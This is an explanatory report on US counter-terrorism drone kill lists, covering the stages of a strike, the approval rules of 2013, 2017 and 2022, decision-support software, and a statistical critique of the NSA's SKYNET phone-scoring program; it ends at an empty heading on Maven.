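# Automated targeting and drone kill lists in counter-terrorism: human oversight, algorithm review and corruption

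## What is a drone kill list, and which parts of the work are automated?

A drone kill list names people whom a state has approved, or proposes to approve, for killing, usually with a missile from a remotely piloted aircraft. The best-documented lists are American. According to PBS's *Inside the CIA's Kill List*, US agencies kept at least three. The National Security Council reviewed one at weekly meetings with the president, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept another without the council's input. Philip Alston, then the United Nations investigator for extrajudicial executions, reported in *Study on targeted killings* (2010) that the US military also had a target list for Afghanistan, which included drug traffickers it suspected of financing the Taliban.

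The wider practice is called targeted killing. Alston defines it as the intentional, premeditated use of lethal force by a state, or by an organised armed group in an armed conflict, against a specific individual who is not in its custody. The term does not exist in international law. It came into common use in 2000, when Israel made public a policy of killing alleged terrorists in the Occupied Palestinian Territories. The killers in Alston's cases used snipers, car bombs and poison as well as aircraft. Drones appeal to states because they put almost none of the state's own people at risk, even over hostile terrain.

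### Named targets and signature strikes

A name reaches an American kill list by nomination, a formal proposal with a file of supporting intelligence. The Intercept, a news site, published secret military slides from 2011 to 2013 that describe the process. Analysts condensed the intelligence on a person into a short profile, known as a "baseball card", and sent it up the hierarchy in a target folder. The officials who must consent to a proposal are called approvers, and in those slides the last approver was the president. In June 2012 the military's list had 16 approved names in Yemen and four in Somalia. More than 200 people died in operations in Yemen that year. The two Yemen figures are not directly comparable because the 16 names exclude the CIA's targets, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people on a list were only some of those killed.

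Much of the rest comes from signature strikes, which target unidentified people on the basis of their behaviour. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* reports that the name apparently comes from the intelligence "signatures" that point to militant activity, and that such attacks may have made up the majority of US strikes in those two countries. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces the practice to early 2008. Until then, American operators in Pakistan had to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader. Under the new rule, they could hit a convoy that looked like one carrying such a leader, as long as they judged the risk to civilians to be low. That summer President Bush relaxed the requirement again, to what one of his officials called a "reasonable man" standard.

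The two kinds of strike overlap. On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen and killed Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that had bombed the warship USS Cole. An analyst who had listened to tapes of his voice for years had just recognised it on a satellite phone call from the car. The strike also killed five other men, including a US citizen the CIA did not know was there. Zenko counts this as a signature strike. It was more plainly a strike on a named man, but the decision to kill the passengers as well depended on something like a signature. The women in the party had got into a second car, and an official said afterwards that the CIA would not have fired otherwise.

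### The six stages of a strike

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) recounts how his phrase became an unofficial slogan and how later versions added words for the attack and its aftermath. By the 2018 edition of the US military's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60*, the six verbs in that title had become the standard steps for acting on a target during an operation. Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging require labour and decisions. Roughly speaking, software does more of the work in the first group and people do more in the second, but software completes none of the six steps alone.

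People and software share the **Find** step. Cameras, phone intercepts and other sensors pick up something of interest, and software helps sift the data. As early as 2012, Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* described signature strikes as the product of constant video surveillance and algorithms that break down people's movements and networks into a "pattern of life". Staff then identify what was detected and decide whether to treat it as a potential target, keep watching it, discard it, or put it on a no-strike list.

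**Fix** means establishing where the target is and confirming what or who it is. Machines do most of the locating. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* describes a device that imitates a mobile phone mast. A drone carries it, the target's phone connects to it, and the signal reveals the phone's position. People have to judge whether the target is the one carrying the phone, and they sometimes get it wrong. The intelligence worker who leaked the slides told The Intercept of hunts in which analysts learned months or years later that they had been following the phone of the target's mother.

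**Track** means keeping the target in view. Sensors supply the signal, and people watch the screen. If they lose the target, they must normally fix it again and may also have to find it again.

People carry out the **Target** step, using software to help with calculations. They check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon, and approve or refuse the attack. For a target already planned and approved, this step only confirms or cancels an earlier decision. In a signature strike, there is no earlier decision about the individual, so far more depends on the judgement made at this step.

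**Engage** is the attack itself. A person gives the order, and the crew must receive and understand it before they fire. They are supposed to keep checking the target until the attack ends.

The **assess** stage is partly automated. Sensors record the impact, and staff make a first estimate of the damage. Estimating who died is harder. The leaked slides show that the military labelled people it had not meant to kill as "enemy killed in action", so a mistaken strike could be recorded as a success. According to the source, the label stayed unless evidence later cleared them.

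The steps can also be combined. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the missiles, JP 3-60 allows for finding and fixing a target almost at once, and for a "much abbreviated" approval process. The doctrine has also changed since 2018. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes an updated version that gives artificial intelligence a larger role in choosing targets. This account is second-hand and from a weak source, so it can't establish which steps have changed.

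### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that suggests or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person. The Pentagon's Maven is one, and press accounts describe the Israeli army's Lavender as another. In 2012 the Pentagon defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy*).

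Suppose a decision-support program and an autonomous drone are each used against the same man. The program scores millions of phone records and puts his name near the top of a list. An analyst then reads his file, an officer approves the strike and a crew fires. The autonomous drone patrols an area with a stored description of him and fires when its sensors report a match. The analyst, the officer or the crew could stop the first attack, but if they all simply trust the ranking, the software has picked the victim in both cases.

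The Pentagon's rules treat autonomous weapons very differently from software that ranks names for a kill list. Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomy since 2012. It sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but prohibits no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the department revised it (Breaking Defense, 2023). A program that ranks names on an office computer is hard to describe as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole software chain behind a strike as a weapon in its own right. It says this would take a new definition, which implies that the present one leaves the software out.

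The definition may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* links the debate over definitions to a dispute earlier that year between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither of those uses includes software that helps an officer choose a target abroad.

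For the years that the leaks cover, the public evidence fits decision support, in which software helps people choose targets. The Intercept's source, who had worked on drone operations, described layers of fallible human interpretation between the intercepted communications and the list. Some critics think that humans no longer make the decision. Reprieve, a legal charity that represents victims of drone strikes, told a British parliamentary committee in 2021 that the United States had openly admitted to letting a computer decide who joins the target list. The evidence it cites does not establish that. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of which phones were in contact, when and where. Hayden was describing the evidence, and he did not say who weighs it. Reprieve also cites leaked slides about a program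 that labelled a journalist as a terrorist courier. That is alarming, but such a label is not approval to add someone to the list.

### The basic legal rules

In an armed conflict, three duties govern every strike. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters, or at civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities at the time. Proportionality means that the civilian harm they expect to cause must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect to gain. Precautions means that they must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. In *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Davis, McNerney and Greenberg point out that distinction is fairly easy to apply to a known commander and much harder when nobody is sure who the target is, as in a signature strike.

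Lawyers dispute whether these rules apply to strikes far from a battlefield. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only to protect life, and only when lesser means, such as capture, would not work. Alston concludes that an operation intended from the start to kill cannot meet that test. The United States says it is in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", wherever they are. Alston doubted this for strikes outside Afghanistan and Iraq. He argued that groups with loose ties or none are not a single party to a war, and that their attacks in most countries had not been long or intense enough to count as an armed conflict. Davis and colleagues leave the question open because the thresholds for intensity and organisation are vague enough for governments to interpret differently. A strike on another country's soil also needs that country's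 consent or a valid claim of self-defence.

### Error, corruption and oversight

Discussing how often a targeting method fails requires four statistical terms. A false positive is a person or object wrongly marked as a target. A false negative is a real target that the method misses. Precision is the share of marked targets that are real. The base rate is the share of the population searched that are real targets.

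A program's precision, the share of the people it marks who are real targets, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population it searches. In an invented province of a million people, 100 are real targets, a base rate of 0.01 percent. If a program finds 90 of them and wrongly marks only one in every thousand of the other people, it produces 90 correct names and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 8 percent. Searching a group with a higher share of real targets would raise the precision without any change to the software.

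The discussion so far concerns honest error. Corruption is the use of the targeting process for private, factional or political gain. In a hypothetical case of error, an analyst links a phone to a militant commander, the commander gives the phone to his cousin, and the missile kills the cousin. In a hypothetical case of corruption, a district police chief pays two informants to swear that a rival landowner is a militant commander. The file looks sound, the approvers sign it, and the missile kills the landowner. A check on whether strikes hit their intended targets would catch the error but miss the corruption, because the landowner was the man on the list.

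States can oversee this work at three points. Approval before a strike covers one case at a time. For example, the US military required two verifiable human sources and substantial further evidence for each name on its Afghan list. An approver who sees only single files is unlikely to notice that a method is wrong nine times in ten. Periodic review is meant to catch such errors through a scheduled examination of a targeting algorithm's data, criteria, error rate and use, separate from the approval of any one strike. The yearly review that Trump ordered in 2026 covers the Pentagon's written policy, not the performance of any program.

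After a targeted killing, investigators start with the dead and ask who they were and why the state chose them. In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that a targeted killing is lawful only if the target's identity is verified, no less harmful means is available, the attack is proportionate, and an independent investigation follows. Alston reported that more than three years later Israel had not disclosed the results of any such investigation.

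## Who decides that a person may be killed?

In the United States, who decides that a person may be killed in a counter-terrorism strike depends on which president's rules are in force. President Obama issued rules for these strikes in May 2013, President Trump replaced them in 2017, and President Biden replaced Trump's version in October 2022. On 30 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's rules and restored his 2017 rules, which have governed such strikes since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2025.

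All three documents were secret at first, and the public versions have passages blacked out. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had to sue to obtain the full 2013 text, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its “Playbook” For Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). The 2013 and 2022 rules exempt "areas of active hostilities". In 2016 these were Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, so commanders there did not have to follow the procedure described below.

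### The route of a nomination under the 2013 rules

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required two decisions. The president first approved an operational plan, which set out the aims, the legal basis, how long the authority would last, and which aircraft and other assets an agency could use. Agencies could then nominate individuals under that plan. Any department in the review could suggest a name, but only the agencies that carried out strikes, the military and the CIA, could formally nominate one.

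The Department of Defense's *Report on Process for Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations* (2014), written for Congress, describes how the Pentagon reviews a military proposal to kill or capture someone, such as a suspected bomb-maker in Yemen. The regional commander sends the proposal to the director for operations on the Joint Staff, who reviews it and passes it to the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretaries for policy and for intelligence, and the department's general counsel, its chief civilian lawyer. The secretary of defense reads their views and gives a conditional approval.

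The nomination comes with a profile of the man, based on all relevant intelligence the agencies have circulated. The profile has to point out gaps in the evidence and any reports that are inconclusive or contradict each other. The general counsel has to confirm that the man would be a lawful target.

The file then goes to the Restricted Counterterrorism Security Group at the White House. The president's senior director for counter-terrorism chairs the group, whose members come from the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the National Counterterrorism Center. The group organises the file and asks for whatever is missing.

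The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence on terrorism from across the government, writes its own assessment of the nomination. This is the main protection against a one-sided file, because it is the only document in the package in which someone other than the nominating agency sets out the intelligence case. The center also built the "disposition matrix", a database of suspects and the options for dealing with each.

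Lawyers at the National Security Council review the general counsel's conclusions and must consult the Justice Department. If the bomb-maker is a US person, a category that includes citizens, the Justice Department must also analyse whether the Constitution allows the government to kill him.

The deputies review the case next. They are the second-in-command officials of eight departments and agencies: State, Defense, the Joint Chiefs, Justice, Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. They ask whether they can "conclude with confidence" that the man meets the standard, and they must consider credible information that casts doubt on it. They also consider whether they could reduce the threat without killing him, how his death would affect American interests in the region, whether the agencies would lose an intelligence source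 because of the strike, and what he might reveal if captured.

The nomination goes last to the principals, who head the same bodies. If all the relevant principals agree, the secretary of defense can approve it himself, once he has told the president he intends to and received confirmation that the president knows. He can't delegate this power. The president decides only if the target is a US person, or if another principal, such as the secretary of state, objects and the secretary of defense still wants to go ahead.

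### What "near certainty" covered

Under the 2013 rules, a person could go on the list only if his activities posed "a continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons". "Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, but the Department of Defense told Congress that it used a broader test. The test took into account how long the opportunity to strike would last, how much harm civilians might suffer if the military missed it, and how likely the strike was to prevent future disastrous attacks. On that reading, a man with no attack planned for this month can still be an imminent threat, because the military may not get another chance to kill him. The ACLU's Jameel Jaffer complained to The Intercept that the released rules did not explain what "continuing" and "imminent" meant, or when a capture counted as feasible.

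Under the rules, the strike itself also required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The agency had to conclude that it could not capture the target, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed. A sixth condition is blacked out.

The released text gives no percentage for near certainty. The protection for bystanders also depends on how officials classify the people around the target. The rules define a non-combatant as someone who may not be targeted under the law of war, which excludes anyone who belongs to an enemy force or is taking a direct part in the fighting. If analysts mistake the target's driver for a fighter, they can be nearly certain that a strike will kill no non-combatants even though it would kill an innocent man.

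Named people got much more scrutiny than other targets, even though mistakes about identity are easiest to make when the people attacked are unidentified. A separate section of the 2013 rules covered "terrorist targets" other than identified individuals, such as vehicles rigged with bombs and explosives stores. The Intercept reads it as the procedure for signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people. Agencies had to use all reasonably available means to find out who the target was, and the president had to approve a plan that described the permitted types of target. The agency then nominated and approved its own targets under the plan. Senior officials seem to have become involved in a particular strike only when there was a disagreement.

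The normal procedure had two other exceptions. If a "fleeting opportunity" arose against a target already approved, the agency could ask the president to approve a plan that differed from the usual one. The president could also approve any lawful strike outside the rules, including one against a person who threatened only the citizens of another country.

Once a year, the National Security Council's staff and the nominating agency had to check whether the intelligence still justified keeping each person on the list. The deputies could recommend a removal then, and any one of them could propose one at any other time. The head of the agency that had nominated the person made the final decision. This arrangement is weak at catching bad nominations because the agency judges its own work.

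The agency that carried out a strike also wrote the report on it, which was due within 48 hours. The report had to explain why the strike met the criteria, estimate the number of combatants killed or wounded, and describe any collateral damage. The visible text does not require the agency to identify the dead.

### The 60-day window in Yemen and Somalia

A Pentagon study of the military's campaign in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 shows how approval worked shortly before the 2013 rules. In the first of two steps on a slide reproduced in The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), a task force of the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the military's most sensitive raids and strikes, built the case against a person and drew up his baseball card. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, the file then went to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs, the secretary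 of defense, the deputies and principals, and finally the president. Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* presents a mock-up of the card as one of the last documents that the president or his delegate would probably see before adding a name to the kill list.

President Obama approved each target but not each strike. His approval gave the task force 60 days to hit the target. Each strike also needed the consent of the regional command, the US ambassador, the CIA's station chief and the government of the country concerned, any of whom could stop it by refusing. The task force had to be nearly certain that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence and nothing contradicting them. For bystanders, the slide required only a low estimate of collateral damage, a looser test than the one the White House announced that same month.

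The host government's consent mattered less in practice than it did on the slide. A former senior Yemeni official told The Intercept that the Americans had almost never coordinated strikes with President Ali Abdullah Saleh. After Saleh's successor took office in 2012, the official said, there was "a big chance" that the Americans would tell his government beforehand. By 2015 a rebel group held the capital, and the official thought the Americans had stopped telling anyone. Somalia's security minister said the Americans normally notified his government in advance, but sometimes only during the operation.

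The 60-day limit was meant to keep approvals from becoming outdated, but it may also have encouraged risky strikes. A former senior special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the intelligence case from the beginning if the time ran out, which could create pressure to fire before then. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU objected that an approval lasting months treats a person as targetable at all times, even when he is not taking part in hostilities.

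Most hunts lasted much longer than 60 days. A longer version of the study, The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), gives a median of about seven months between approval and the end of the hunt. Eleven of the 14 people on the approved list on 1 January 2012 were still on it when the study period ended. The military must therefore have renewed many approvals several times. The slides do not show whether anyone reviewed the evidence again each time or just extended the date.

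### The case for faster decisions

The same slides contain the best public figures on how long approval took. Of 24 proposals the military submitted, officials had approved ten, rejected four and were still reviewing the other ten. Approval took 79 days on average, but one very slow case raised that figure, and more than half of the approvals came within 36 days.

Klein (2015), in *A Response to the “Drone Papers”*, took these numbers as a sign that the system worked. Even the fastest approval took 27 days, the agencies had been gathering intelligence on the targets for an average of six years, and the military's own analysts described the process as an obstacle. He has a point, because officials who reject four of the 14 proposals they decide on are not approving everything they receive. But a slow process can still approve the wrong person, and these figures don't measure how often that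 happened.

In the military's view, delay lets targets escape. One of the slides lists "problems with approval authorities", command problems and an aircraft malfunction among the causes of a failed strike in Somalia in June 2011 on a man code-named Peckham. The task force killed him seven months later. The Trump administration made a broader argument for speed in its 2017 rules, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. It said that al-Qaeda and Islamic State networks had spread across the globe, so the heads of agencies needed more power and flexibility to act against them.

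The timings in the slides give only limited support to that argument. The median target took almost five years to develop, just over a month to approve, and about seven months to hunt down. Removing the approvers would have saved about five weeks. The study criticised the near-certainty standard for requiring more surveillance and reducing the chances to strike, so relaxing the standard would probably have saved more time than shortening the list of approvers. A quick route to the president also already existed for fleeting opportunities.

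### What the 2017 rules changed

Officials approved each person as a target under the 2013 rules, but under the 2017 rules they approve "operating principles", which can cover a single operation, a set of targets or "a persistent campaign of direct action". An agency's proposal describes the targets, the expected pace of strikes, and how far down the hierarchy the power to approve strikes will go. It does not have to distinguish named high-value targets from anyone else.

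The president must approve the operating principles if they cover a terrorist group that no earlier proposal has covered. Two other situations require his approval, but most of their description is blacked out in the released text. In all other cases the interagency group reviews the proposal and the deputies give final consent, unless the departments disagree. An official with delegated authority can then approve a strike without sending the target's name to Washington.

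The standard also changed. The 2013 rules required the individual's own activities to pose a continuing, imminent threat. The 2017 White House rules instead apply the test to the individual's group, which must either be engaged in ongoing hostilities against the United States or pose such a threat. The strike must also be reasonably necessary to deal with the group, but it can qualify "as part of a broader campaign". The 2017 rules could therefore permit the killing of a low-ranking guard whose own activities would not have met the 2013 standard.

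The rules still require near certainty that no non-combatant will be injured or killed, although agencies can ask for an exception in their proposals. They also still state a general preference for capture, but the agency that will carry out the operation decides whether capture is practical. The public can't tell how sure an operator must be that the right person is there, because censors removed that standard.

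The checks after a strike became looser. Agencies have 14 days to report, but they can count from the end of a whole campaign or wait until its approval comes up for renewal. In a campaign with no fixed end, agencies might not formally report an error from the first week to the White House for many months. The released text provides for an annual review of the rules but not of each listed person.

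### The 2022 memorandum and the return to the 2017 rules

Under President Biden, the president again made the decision on each individual name. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required each agency to draw up a plan for every country where it wanted to carry out strikes and to get the president's approval for it. Agency heads then submitted names, and the interagency group, the National Counterterrorism Center, the lawyers and the deputies reviewed each one. The president's national security staff could also send the names to the principals, or go straight to the president for a decision.

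Each approval lasted until the next annual review, when the president again decided who would stay on the list. An agency that had not nominated a person could still kill him under its own country plan. A strike on anyone not on the list needed a variance, a special permission that the president could give case by case or in advance within a country plan. Signature strikes therefore remained possible, but they needed some form of presidential approval.

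The memorandum was also stricter about reporting. Agencies had to notify the White House immediately after an operation, send a first report within 48 hours and a formal one within seven days, and give the number and identities of the people killed, injured or captured. There was a large exemption for self-defence: agencies could use their existing powers, without going through the procedure, to protect Americans or foreign partners who were under attack or faced an imminent one.

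Biden's system lasted a little over two years. The White House report that records Trump's reversal gives no reason for it. It also lists the use of force during 2025 in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria, Yemen, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. In the Caribbean and Pacific, the strikes targeted drug-trafficking groups that the administration had designated as terrorist organisations, and it based those strikes on the president's constitutional powers. The report does not make clear whether the 2017 procedure applied to those strikes.

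| | 2013 rules | 2017 rules (in force again since January 2025) | 2022 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The military or the CIA nominates a person | An agency head proposes operating principles for an operation or campaign | An agency head submits a name |
| Who approves | The agency head if the principals all agree; otherwise the president | The deputies, or the president for a new group and in two redacted cases; strikes then follow the agreed delegation | The president, for every name |
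| Threat standard | The person poses a continuing, imminent threat to US persons | The group is fighting the United States or poses such a threat | The person belongs to an approved group and poses such a threat |
| Certainty about the target | Near certainty that he is present | Redacted | Near certainty that he belongs to the group; the rest partly redacted |
| Certainty about bystanders | Near certainty of no harm to non-combatants | The same | The same |
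| Review interval | Yearly, for each listed person | Yearly for the rules; operating principles may set their own review period | Yearly, for each listed person |
| Report afterwards | Within 48 hours | Within 14 days of the end of the operation or campaign, or at renewal | At once, then within 48 hours and seven days |

### How many people have to agree?

The released texts allow only a rough estimate of how many people had to agree to a nomination. Under the 2013 rules, an undisputed military nomination needed the agreement of about nine people. These were the Pentagon's general counsel and the heads of the eight bodies, assuming all eight counted as "relevant principals". About a dozen others, including the deputies and the under secretaries, gave a view during the process. In a disputed case the minimum fell to three, because the general counsel, the secretary of defense and the president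 could go ahead over everyone else's objections.

Under the 2022 memorandum, at least three people also had to agree on a name. The agency head proposed it, the agency's general counsel cleared it and the president approved it. The deputies and the interagency group gave advice. The 2013 rules therefore required more people to agree in the normal case, while the 2022 memorandum made one elected official responsible for every name.

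Under the 2017 rules, a single strike could need approval from only one official. The agency head, the general counsel and the deputies agree on the operating principles at the start, and each proposal then determines how far the authority to approve strikes is delegated. The proposals are secret, so the public does not know who has the final say. It could be a cabinet member or a commander in the field.

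A long list of approvers is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because all of them work for the same president and most read a file that the nominating agency prepared. If that agency has linked a phone to the wrong man, everyone who reads its profile is likely to repeat the mistake. A second assessment of the underlying intelligence, like the one from the National Counterterrorism Center, probably adds more protection than several extra approvers. The 2017 rules call for such an assessment only "where feasible", and it covers the operating principles, so it need not examine each person.

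### The lawyers' part

Under all three sets of rules, the general counsel of the agency that wants to carry out the strike does the first legal review. Lawyers at the National Security Council then check the conclusions and consult other departments. This gives the lawyers an effective veto at the start, but their opinion can be old by the time anyone acts on it. The leaked slides describe a target in Yemen code-named Rhodes, whom the general counsel's office cleared as a target in 2010 and the task force killed in July 2012. The 2013 rules called for a new legal review each year only "as appropriate".

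Uniformed lawyers, known as judge advocates, have no named role in the released procedures. They advise commanders, so they matter more when commanders have more authority. In February 2025, three weeks after the administration returned to the 2017 rules, which gave commanders more freedom, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the most senior judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The move does not prove that any strike has had a worse legal review.

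### What the redactions hide

Some of the missing passages would answer basic questions about who can be killed. The White House rules of 2013 list what a target's profile must contain, but the whole list is blacked out, so outsiders can't check whether an approver learns how many sources support a claim. One of the six questions for the deputies is also missing. The 2022 memorandum defines "near certainty", but the definition is missing from the released copy. The operational plans, operating principles and country plans are also secret, and they contain most of the details that decide a real case, such as which groups an agency can target and for how long.

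The public parts of the three sets of rules do not mention software. An agency must tell the approvers about gaps and contradictions in its intelligence, but no public provision requires it to disclose that a program first picked out the person, or how often that program is wrong. The yearly reviews of 2013 and 2022 covered the people on the list but not the methods used to put them there.

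## How does software pick out people and places to strike?

Software helps find targets in two ways. Some programs, reportedly including Israel's Lavender, score people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known militants. The best-documented example is SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) built to search phone records. Other programs find objects such as vehicles and rocket launchers in images, then help staff choose which weapon to use. The main American one is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and now uses across the armed forces.

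### Scoring phones: SKYNET

The Intercept (2015) published two sets of secret NSA slides about SKYNET that Edward Snowden had leaked. The agency was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. A courier can lead his pursuers to the man he works for, as one did in the hunt for Osama bin Laden. The more technical set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. It describes an attempt to start with a handful of couriers' phones and find others used in a similar way.

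The search used metadata, the records of calls without their content. According to the companion slides from the NSA, these came from Pakistan's major phone companies. The search covered about 55 million "selectors", meaning phone numbers and SIM cards, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Selectors don't match people one to one, because one person can own several phones and a family can share one.

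For each phone, the software calculated 80 features, or measurements of how its user travelled and called, such as the number of different phone masts it connected to and the number of calls it received each day. The companion slides list behaviour that analysts found suspicious, such as only receiving calls, or often switching off the phone or changing its SIM card. Analysts could also ask who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. The courier search did not follow chains of calls from known suspects, so a phone could score highly without ever having contacted one.

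The NSA had data on seven phones that it believed belonged to couriers. It used six of them, plus 100,000 phones picked at random, to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups. It assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers. It then checked how highly the classifier scored the seventh phone, and repeated the training and testing until it had tested each of the seven. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees into a score. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

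To turn scores into decisions, someone must choose a threshold and treat every phone above it as suspicious. The NSA reported its results at the threshold where the program found half the couriers. There, the random forest wrongly marked 0.18 percent of the other phones. A simpler method, which measured how much each phone differed from the average courier's, had wrongly marked at least 20 percent. The NSA then added more examples of supposed courier phones from its own intelligence reports, and the random forest's false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

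Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said that these results would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the agency did not appear to have used new data for the test. The slides contradict this, as they describe holding back each courier's phone from training in turn. Ball's other complaint, that there were too few known terrorists to train and test on, is much harder to answer. The test used 100,000 ordinary phones, so a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent means eight phones. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to double that figure. The claim that the program finds half of all couriers is based on three or four phones out of seven.

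### What a 0.008 percent false-alarm rate means

Even if the rate is exactly right, it marks a lot of innocent people when the NSA applies it to 55 million phones. Precision depends on the base rate, but the slides do not say how many couriers there were. Suppose there were 1,000. This is an assumption, and probably a generous one for people who served a few leaders in hiding. Treating each phone as one person, the calculation is:

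- False alarms: 0.008 percent of 55 million = 4,400
- Couriers found: half of 1,000 = 500
- Precision: 500 ÷ (500 + 4,400) = about 10 percent

About nine in ten of the people marked would not be couriers. The share who were couriers would fall to about 1 percent if the country had only 100 couriers, and rise to about 53 percent if it had 10,000.

A higher threshold marks fewer innocent people but misses more couriers. The table below has three rows, each of which assumes 1,000 couriers. The middle row uses the NSA's rates, and the other two use invented rates to show the trade-off.

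| Threshold | Couriers found | Couriers missed | False-alarm rate | Innocent people marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (invented) | 100 | 900 | 0.0005% | 275 | 27% |
| As in the slides | 500 | 500 | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |
| Low (invented) | 900 | 100 | 1% | 550,000 | 0.2% |

The right threshold depends on how the list is used. If the NSA only uses it to choose which phones to look at next, 4,400 false alarms may be acceptable wasted work. If being on the list makes someone much more likely to be targeted with a missile, even the high threshold is terrible, because almost three in four of the people it marks are innocent.

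Discussions of SKYNET often cite a larger number. E-International Relations' *Death by Data*, for example, repeats a claim that the program would misclassify 15,000 people. At the NSA's rate, the search would have to cover about 190 million people to produce that figure, roughly Pakistan's whole population at the time. The slides describe a search of 55 million phones, which gives 4,400.

The NSA did not have to examine everyone above that threshold, and its slides focus on the 500 highest-scoring phones. It was already monitoring 21 of them, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random selection of 500. The NSA took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The matches show that the program could find people who interested the NSA, but not that it could find couriers, because the agency monitors phones for many reasons. The 21 included phones that it linked to the Taliban and to Pakistan's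 own spy agency, and one that it labelled only "Sikh Extremist". If the 0.64 refers to the same 55 million phones, the NSA was monitoring about 70,000 of them, far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders could have had.

### The journalist with the high score

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable user of the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Some later accounts, including *Death by Data*, leave out the travel condition and call him the highest-scoring target.

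Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden and reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda for years. His work required him to travel to the places where their members lived and to contact people who knew them. The mistake was to infer from this behaviour that he worked for al-Qaeda. The program may have measured the behaviour accurately, and more accurate phone data would not have fixed the error, because call records do not show whether someone made a journey as a reporter or as a courier.

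The slide also describes Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. That label probably did not come from SKYNET. The slide gives his ID number in a government database of more than a million terrorism suspects, which suggests another part of the government had suspected him first.

No public source shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. Grothoff and Porup's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016) made that connection in its headline, based partly on Michael Hayden's remark about metadata. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed both that account and The Intercept's. The slides give the headline little support, since they describe the findings as preliminary and include a "human in the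 loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which deserve attention. The figure of thousands is an estimate of how many phones the program would wrongly mark, not a count of people killed.

It is unclear what happened to a person after an analyst picked him from the list. The NSA would not tell The Intercept how it used the information. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that the agency also did not respond when asked whether the program or a version of it was still running. The agency would most likely use such a score at the very start of the process, to decide whose phone to watch next. That could still matter a great deal, since a person nobody watches is unlikely to get a target file.

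### Finding objects: how Maven began

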